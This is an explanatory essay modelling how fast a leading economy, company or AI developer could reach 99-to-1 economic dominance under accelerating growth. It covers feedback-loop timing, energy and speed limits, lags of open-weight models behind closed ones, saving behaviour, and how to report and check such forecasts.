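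A lead can also expire on a fixed date. In the same essay on outgrowing the world, Forethought considers a company with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI. The company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion, just over half of the combined total. A 99-to-1 lead over the rest of the world would require 39,600 times its starting capital, which takes 15.3 doublings, or one every 18 days. Forethought bets against even monthly doubling immediately after AI can do all human work, though a later note calls it more plausible once a software explosion has ended.

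### Why a feedback loop of fixed length never blows up

The hyperbolic equation treats growth as continuous, so every new machine immediately helps to build the next one. In reality, each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that including it completely changes the result.

If each turn takes a fixed time, say a year, only finitely many turns happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount to a finite size, so the size at that date is finite, however strong the feedback. For example, if a quantity A gains A² at each turn, the continuous equation reaches infinity at a finite date, but the version in turns grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, and never reaches infinity. The size also stays finite at every date if the turns get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

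A blow-up requires infinitely many turns to fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example, where each turn takes half as long as the one before. If the nth turn takes 1/n years instead, the total passes 7 years after a thousand turns and 14 after a million, and it grows without limit. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is a slightly faster decline, infinitely many turns take about 101 years in total.

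Ord proves that a blow-up occurs exactly when the lengths of the turns add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Multiplying A by 2^A at every turn gives no blow-up if the turns shorten only as 1/n, while adding just 1/n at the nth turn gives one if the turns shorten as 1/n^1.01. In a loop with turns of fixed length, the doubling time can still fall towards zero because each turn contains more and more doublings, so a shrinking doubling time is not evidence of an approaching blow-up.

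Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times, the time each round of improvement takes, can get arbitrarily close to zero. They range from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the software around it, to decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the process. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new frontier model takes about three months, printing enough new chips to matter takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Some of these lags would shorten as AI improved. The slowest loops are those that enlarge the physical economy, which matters most for wealth.

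### The calculation in yearly steps

A small change to the worked example shows how much this affects dominance. Take B = 0.55, a lead of 1.5 and a starting growth rate of 69% a year, the continuous rate that doubles an economy in one year. Instead of growing continuously, each economy now reinvests once a year. With the leader's starting size as the unit, each year turns a size y into

y × (1 + 0.693 × y^0.55)

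| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 4 | 24 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 6 | 1,230 | 135 | 90% |
| 7 | 43,800 | 1,530 | 96.6% |
| 8 | 10.9 million | 61,200 | 99.4% |

The leader passes 99% after eight years. The continuous formula gives 2.6 years, at which point this leader would hold about 67%.

Some of the delay comes from the starting rate, since an economy that adds 69% once a year has not quite doubled after a year. If the starting rate is 100% instead, the economy doubles in the first year and the leader reaches 99% after seven steps. The rest of the delay arises because output made in one year doesn't help to produce more until the next, whereas in the continuous version output made in January helps by February. This wait slows the faster-growing economy more.

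Shorter steps bring the result closer to the formula:

| Length of one step | Steps to pass 99% | Time | Growth of the leader by then | Share one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 | 8 years | 10.9 million-fold | 96.6% |
| Three months | 16 | 4 years | 47,000-fold | 98.2% |
| One month | 37 | 3 years 1 month | 8,600-fold | 98.9% |
| Continuous | none | 2 years 7 months | 1,060-fold | none |

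*Growth per step starts at 69% divided by the number of steps in a year.*

With monthly steps, the continuous formula gives a date six months too early, which is tolerable given the uncertainty in B. The required expansion is eight times what the formula gives, partly because the leader overshoots the target in its last step. With yearly steps, the formula's time to dominance is off by a factor of three and its expansion by a factor of ten thousand.

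The formula's accuracy depends on how long each step is compared with the doubling time. Yearly steps cause little error in an economy that doubles every 22 years, because each step is less than a twentieth of the doubling time. The formula becomes unreliable once the economy doubles within one turn of its feedback loop, which eventually happens on a hyperbolic path if the loop's length is fixed.

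By the end of the eighth year, the larger expansion in the yearly case would leave the two economies needing nearly 700 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels covering all the world's land would stop supplying enough energy during the sixth year, when the leader's share is between 82% and 90%. With continuous growth, the leader's share would have reached 98% within the same limit.

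### Limits on speed

The leader in this example grows 249-fold in its eighth year. No feedback loop that runs through mines and factories could plausibly do that in one turn. If an economy can grow at most tenfold in each yearly turn, the leader's share stops rising at 90%, because from then on both economies grow tenfold every year. If an economy can at most double in each turn, the share stops rising at 65%.

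Ord sketches a path with such a limit. Growth starts at a steady, human pace, then accelerates as automation shortens the loop. Once the loop can get no shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it levels off at a ceiling. If two principals follow this path with a constant lag between them, the lead widens only while the loop is getting shorter, then stays fixed. It disappears when the follower reaches the ceiling, one lag after the leader, unless the leader has used it to take something the follower can't get back.

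By the lag rule, the fastest possible doubling time caps the ratio in the steady phase. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this doubling time for solar power from the energy payback time, the time a panel needs to generate as much energy as it took to make. Present panels need about a year. A thin plastic panel that lasts only one year, with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, could generate that much energy in about ten days. After accounting for factories, construction time and transport delays, the series concludes that the energy supply could double every ten days to a month at best. Robots and chips might take longer to double because their supply chains are longer.

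| Fastest possible doubling time | Highest share from a lead of 1.5 | Highest share from a lead of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | over 99.9% | 59% |
| One month | 99.6% | 53% |
| Three months | 86% | 51% |

*For b = 0.55 and a current doubling time of one year. The lags are about eight months and about five days.*

A lead of 1.5 still allows dominance if the economy can eventually double every month. If the doubling time can't fall below ten days, the leader reaches 99% less than a day later than the formula predicts. A leader 1% ahead is only about five days ahead in time, so its lead can reach 99 to 1 only if the doubling time falls to about 19 hours or less. Such speeds may be possible for software alone. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years, though they present this as a theoretical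 limit, not a forecast.

Ord also shows that, without assuming a particular equation, nobody can tell from measurements over a limited range whether growth would blow up, because faster growth at a larger size can make up for slow growth at a smaller one. The dominance calculation is less affected because it needs the equation to hold only until the required expansion is complete. For the calculation to hold with a lead of 1.5 at b = 0.55, growth must keep accelerating through about ten doublings.

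## Which parameter ranges give months, years or decades

A leader that starts 50% ahead could take anywhere from six weeks to almost three centuries to reach 99 to 1, depending on its own-scale exponent b and its current doubling time. The next table gives the time for five exponents and four doubling times.

| Own-scale exponent b | Doubles in 20 years | Doubles in 5 years | Doubles in 1 year | Doubles in 1 month | Growth the leader needs |
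|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | never | never | no amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 268 years (E) | 67 years (E) | 13 years (E) | 13 months (E, S) | 3 × 10^11-fold |
| 0.3 | 92 years (E) | 23 years (E) | 4.6 years (E) | 4.6 months (E, S) | 34,000-fold |
| 0.55 | 51 years | 13 years | 2.6 years | 11 weeks (S) | 1,060-fold |
| 1 | 29 years | 7.2 years | 17 months | 6 weeks (S) | 196-fold |

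*E: needs more energy than all the sunlight reaching the Earth, if energy use grows in step with output. S: needs an economy that can double about every three days.*

Every cell assumes a single rival, equal saving, no copying and no benefit from the size of the total economy, so that B equals b. Each cell also combines one assumption about the exponent with one about speed:

| Input | What has to be true |
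|---|---|
| b = 0 | Size gives no advantage, as seems to be the case for modern countries |
| b = 0.1 | Software research has modest returns, or rivals share most of the benefits of scale |
| b = 0.3 | Software research has good returns and little duplicated effort, or the leader keeps about half of Roodman's world exponent to itself |
| b = 0.55 | Roodman's exponent holds again and the leader keeps all of it |
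| b = 1 | Growth is proportional to a principal's own size; no estimate for a country or company is this high |
| 20 years | The economy grows slightly faster than now |
| 5 years | Automation has raised growth to about 15% a year |
| 1 year | Machines do nearly all physical work, and owners reinvest most of the output |
| 1 month | The economy grows about as fast as solar power could expand at best |

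Energy limits rule out the two low exponents for an economy confined to Earth. At b = 0.3, the two economies together would need about 375 PW, more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. If growth stopped at 54 PW, Forethought's estimate of the limit for solar power on Earth, the leader's share would be 96%. At b = 0.55, the two economies would need only 12 PW.

At all four positive exponents, a rival two thirds as large trails by 0.60 to 0.72 of the leader's current doubling time. To reach a 99% share, the leader has to double 6.6 times within that lag, so its economy must eventually double in about a tenth of the time it takes now. If it now doubles every 20 years, that means every two years, which the fastest-growing countries have not managed but an automated economy might. If it now doubles every month, that means every three days. *The AI Industrial Explosion* put the fastest possible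 doubling of the energy supply at ten days to a month. With ten-day doublings, the leader's share in the one-month case would stop at about 80%.

The fastest cell without a mark is therefore 17 months, and it requires an exponent of 1. At b = 0.55, the unmarked cells run from 2.6 to 51 years. Dominance in physical output within months requires a much larger lead. A leader that starts ten times as large as its rival, already doubles every month and can't grow any faster reaches 99 to 1 in about six months. This happens because at b = 0.55 the smaller economy takes more than six months to reach the leader's starting size and growth rate.

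Neither mark applies directly to software. Forethought's simulation assumes that software can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and software might double in days. That would allow the growth required at b = 0.3 and above, and possibly the 3 × 10^11-fold growth required at b = 0.1. In most of the marked cells, a principal could therefore lead by 99 to 1 in software without coming close to 99% of wealth.

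If part of the exponent is shared, the dates at low values of b come much sooner, but the required growth stays the same. The required growth, in the last column of the grid, is therefore safer to rely on than the dates.

### Today's world economy and an automated one

Suppose two blocs produce 60% and 40% of world output, and B = b = 0.55. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to the Khaleej Times.

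1. Growth of 3.1% over a year is a continuous rate of 3.05%, which gives a world doubling time of 22.7 years.
2. The world grows at 92% of the leading bloc's rate, so the leader's own doubling time is 20.9 years.
3. Multiplying by 2.57 gives 54 years.

Leaving out the second step gives 58 years, and the earlier figure of 57 years, based on the OECD's forecast, was also calculated without it. The same three steps give 49 years with the IMF's 2027 forecast of 3.4%, and 55 years with the 3.0% that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected for 2026. Because revisions of a few tenths of a percentage point can move the date by several years, "about half a century" is a better forecast than "49 years".

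The exponent matters more than these revisions, and anyone can check it against future growth. On this path, world growth has to rise to about 3.8% a year by 2036 and 5.4% by 2050. If it is still near 3% in the mid-2030s, the calculation no longer applies. Current growth rates also give little sign that larger economies grow faster. The Khaleej Times reports that the IMF raised its forecasts especially for suppliers of AI hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand, while the war in the Middle East pushed several Gulf economies into recession.

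With a one-year doubling time, the estimate for a fully automated economy, the same lead takes 2.6 years to grow to 99 to 1, counted from when automation is nearly complete. If automation took 15 years and b stayed at zero until then, the leader would reach 99 to 1 in 17.6 years from now, and almost all the uncertainty would be about when automation arrives.

Automating first saves a leader little time. If it starts doubling yearly, with b = 0.55, a year before its rival does, it reaches 99 to 1 after about 2.5 years instead of 2.6. But the head start cuts the growth it needs from 1,060-fold to about 210-fold, so a ceiling on growth is much less likely to stop it.

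### A company against the rest of the world

In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. In his scenario, the company is the first to automate AI research and uses this lead to gain a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI chips or lobbying for favourable regulation. It would then control almost all cognitive labour but would still need factories and machines.

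The company can't simply buy them. Davidson notes that even spending a trillion dollars a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would not be enough to overtake the rest of the world. In the calculation described earlier, he therefore gives the company $1 trillion of capital against $400 trillion elsewhere and assumes the company's capital doubles every month for nine months.

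His target is half of the world's capital, and he assumes that the rest of the world doesn't grow. The next table raises the target to 99% and lets the rest of the world grow. Each side has a constant growth rate, so the company doesn't grow faster as it gets larger.

| Rest of the world's capital | Company doubles monthly: half | Company doubles monthly: 99% | Company doubles yearly: half | Company doubles yearly: 99% |
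|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 8.6 months | 15.3 months | 8.6 years | 15.3 years |
| Grows 3.1% a year | 8.7 months | 15.3 months | 9.0 years | 16 years |
| Doubles every two years | 9.0 months | 15.9 months | 17 years | 31 years |
| Doubles every year | 9.4 months | 16.7 months | never | never |

Rivals' growth matters little if the company's capital doubles every month, but it matters a great deal if the capital doubles every year, because the company's lead grows only at the difference between the two growth rates. A yearly doubling also means that the monopoly has to last nine years instead of nine months, without any competitor automating its own research or any government intervening. Davidson expects governments to have strong national security reasons to intervene.

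The starting capital matters less than the growth rates. A company that starts with $100 billion instead of $1 trillion needs 3.3 more doublings, which add about three months in one case and more than three years in the other.

The company's growth could also accelerate. With b = 0.55 and capital that now doubles every year, it would pass the rest of the world after about 2.5 years and reach 99 to 1 after 2.6, even if other economies kept growing at today's rate. By then its capital would be doubling daily. If no economy can double faster than once a month, the company would reach dominance after about 3.1 years. Total capital would then be about 108 times as large as now. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach roughly 2 PW, so energy would not stop the company.

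But the company's size is a disadvantage. At b = 0.55, with equal technology and saving, the rest of the world would grow 27 times as fast because it is so much larger. The company has to make up that whole difference with technology others lack, and it loses the advantage as soon as they obtain it. Davidson thinks a company may be better at keeping its secrets than a country, because it can coordinate its own sales more easily. He judges the scenario plausible but unlikely.

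### Two AI developers four months apart

How long a developer could keep such a monopoly depends on how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which only their developers can run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

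By the lag rule, a developer four months ahead reaches 99 to 1 when the quantity in question doubles 6.6 times in those four months, or about once every 18 days. Other measurements of the lag give somewhat different figures:

| Measurement | Lag | Doubling time needed for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 14 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 18 days |
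| Epoch AI, same months, stricter test | 6 months | 28 days |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 28–32 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 14 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 27 days |

Under the stricter test, an open model has caught up with a closed model only if its estimated score is higher. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports the lags of two models as of 3 December. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the group's findings, gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

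The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the average lag nearly eight months and the required doubling time about five weeks. The post adds that some private results may exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies that run open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

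These lags can be used to calculate when a 99-to-1 ratio would occur only if ratios of the measured quantity are meaningful. Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks, and a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80, so the average gap of eight points does not directly translate into a share of anything. Effective compute does have meaningful ratios. Forethought estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, which makes a four-month lead equal to a factor of 2.2. For the same lead to equal a factor of 99, the exponential growth rate would have to be six times as high, which means effective compute would grow about a million-fold a year.

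Software could improve that fast after AI takes over AI research. At the median speed in Forethought's simulation, one doubling every 11 days, a four-month lead would be a factor of about 2,000 if the follower still took four months to catch up. But the measured lag already reflects copying, since open developers learn from what closed developers publish and sell. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied and improved on American training techniques. If better AI also sped up copying, the lag would shrink along with the doubling time.

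Even a 99-fold lead in effective compute would not amount to a 99% share of income. The lag of open models behind closed ones limits how long a closed developer can charge extra for a given ability, since after about four months customers can download a comparable model and run it themselves. Davidson's nine-month monopoly is longer than that lag was in early 2026, by either of Epoch AI's tests. The lag figures compare open models with the best closed one, so they don't measure the gap between two closed developers or two countries.

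### An owner who spends and an owner who saves

Now take two owners with equal wealth and the same technology, one of whom reinvests everything while the other consumes part of its income. The time to 99 to 1, in units of the saver's current doubling time, is

- with b = 0: 6.6 / (share consumed)
- with b above 0: blow-up time × (99^b − 1) / (99^b − share reinvested)

| Share consumed | b = 0: time | b = 0: growth of the saver | b = 0.55: time | b = 0.55: growth of the saver |
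|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 10^20-fold | 2.60 | 5,700-fold |
| 50% | 13.3 | 9,800-fold | 2.51 | 320-fold |
| 80% | 8.3 | 310-fold | 2.45 | 144-fold |

With a scale effect, neither the amount consumed nor the size of a lead does much to change the date of near-total dominance. Any difference puts one owner ahead, and that owner then grows faster. Without a scale effect, the time to dominance is inversely proportional to the share consumed.

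The columns for b = 0 usually describe private wealth better, because two investors who hold shares in the same companies earn the same percentage return, whatever the size of their portfolios. If the return is 5% a year after inflation, a fully reinvested fortune doubles in about 14 years, and an owner who consumes half the income falls behind it by 99 to 1 after 184 years. In an economy where reinvested wealth doubles yearly, that takes 13 years. Binder's industrial estimate puts it at about 17 years, because an economy that reinvests only half its output still doubles every 20 months.

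By then the spender is far richer than at the start. With b = 0 and half of income consumed, its wealth has grown 99-fold, and it has also spent as much each year as it reinvested. An owner who cares only about consumption may reasonably accept that, but one who cares about votes in a company or bidding for land in fixed supply may not.

The two cases differ most in whether the spender can stop falling behind. Suppose the spender consumes half its income for one year, while the saver's wealth is doubling yearly, and reinvests everything afterwards. With b = 0, the ratio rises to 1.41 and stays there. With b = 0.55, the year of spending puts the spender half a year behind the saver on the same growth path. The ratio is already 1.63 when the spender changes its behaviour, and the saver still reaches 99 to 1 after 2.58 years, less than a month later than the 2.51 years it would take if the spender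 never changed. However, the saver now has to grow about 1,700-fold to get there, so it is more likely to reach a ceiling on growth first.

### Reporting a date that may never come

In all these cases except the company's at a constant growth rate and the savers' at b = 0, the result depends on an exponent that could well be zero or negative. The blow-up time is proportional to 1/B, so averaging the forecast dates is useless. Positive values of B close to zero give extremely distant dates, and negative values give dates in the past, which a spreadsheet will still include in the average.

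If a forecaster thinks b is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6 (an illustrative range, not an estimate), the average b is 0.2, which gives 6.8 doubling times at a lead of 1.5. But takeover never happens in the quarter of the range where b is zero or negative. In the rest, the times become so long as b approaches zero that their average is infinite, and a simulated average keeps rising slowly with more draws.

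Each draw should go through the following steps:

1. Pick values for b, the current doubling time and the lead.
2. If b is zero or negative, record "no takeover".
3. Calculate the required expansion. If it exceeds the ceiling, record "no takeover".
4. Calculate the lag and divide it by 6.6. If the economy can't double that fast, record "no takeover".
5. Otherwise, record the date.

The next table gives the share of draws with no takeover first, then the median and range of takeover dates in the remaining draws. It uses the range of b above and a lead of 1.5.

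| Ceiling | Draws with no takeover | Median of the rest | Middle 80% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4.6 doubling times | 2.6 to 22 |
| 54 PW, Forethought's limit on Earth | 75% | 2.8 doubling times | 2.4 to 3.3 |

The ceiling stops every draw with b below 0.4, because those leaders need to grow too much. This makes a takeover much less likely, but the remaining dates are earlier and more certain. A headline such as "dominance in about three doubling times" would be correct for the second row but would omit that dominance occurs in only one draw in four. A forecaster's best guess of b = 0.2 gives a date of 6.8 doubling times, but the leader would have to grow 1.8 million-fold by then, which is impossible on Earth.

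Uncertainty about the doubling time is easier to handle, because the time to dominance is proportional to it. If the doubling time is between 1 and 22 years, and is as likely to be 1 to 2 years as 2 to 4 or 4 to 8, its median is 4.7 years. The median time to dominance in the second row is then about 13 years, with a middle range of roughly 4 to 45 years. Almost all of this spread comes from the doubling time.

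That calculation draws b and the doubling time independently, which is probably wrong. A doubling time of 22 years describes the present economy, where b seems to be close to zero, while one year describes an automated economy, where b might be higher. Drawing them separately produces many histories that combine today's slow growth with a strong scale effect, as in the half-century forecast for today's world economy. Drawing the type of economy first, then the inputs that fit it, is better.

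Forethought's simulation of a software explosion samples its inputs evenly on a log scale, and in about 40% of cases progress never accelerates after the first jump. It therefore reports how often at least three or ten years of progress happen in one year, rather than an average date. Tadepalli's simulation gives an explosion in 49% of draws, but the result depends heavily on efficiency progress. The share rises from 0% in the fifth of draws where efficiency progress is slowest to 85% in the fifth where it is fastest. Any forecast of dominance would be more useful with the same breakdown for b.

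If a single summary is needed, the probability of dominance by a given year is the best choice, because draws without a takeover never add to it. A median over all draws also works if "never" counts as later than any date, and in the second row that median is "never".

### Judging someone else's estimate

These checks need only a calculator, and most of them need only figures that a forecaster should already have given.

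1. Find out what grows. Software, physical capital, output and wealth have different doubling times, and a forecast in weeks almost always concerns software.
2. Trace the exponent to its source. World data give B, so look for separate evidence that the leader keeps the benefits of its own size. If there is none, calculate the result for b = 0 as well.
3. Check whose doubling time it is, and which one. The leader may grow faster than the whole economy, and the next doubling will be shorter than the current doubling time.
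4. Look at what the rivals do. Leaving them at their present size is harmless if the leader doubles monthly and misleading if it doubles yearly.
5. Compare the thresholds. A company that passes half of the world's capital still needs 6.6 more doublings to reach 99%, even if everyone else stands still.
6. Calculate the required expansion and multiply it by present energy use. If the combined economy has to grow more than about 3,000-fold, ask how output could grow so much faster than energy use, or where off the Earth the energy would come from.
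7. Divide the lag by 6.6 and ask whether anything of the kind in question has ever doubled that fast, or could.
8. Compare the speed of copying with the speed of growth. At b = 0.55, a 50% lead shrinks if copying halves it in less than two of the leader's doubling times.
9. Ask how much each side consumes, and whether the follower could start saving more before the gap becomes too wide.
10. Look for the probability that no takeover happens. If the forecast gives only a date, try the calculation again with an exponent half as large and see whether the leader still reaches 99% before it runs into a limit.
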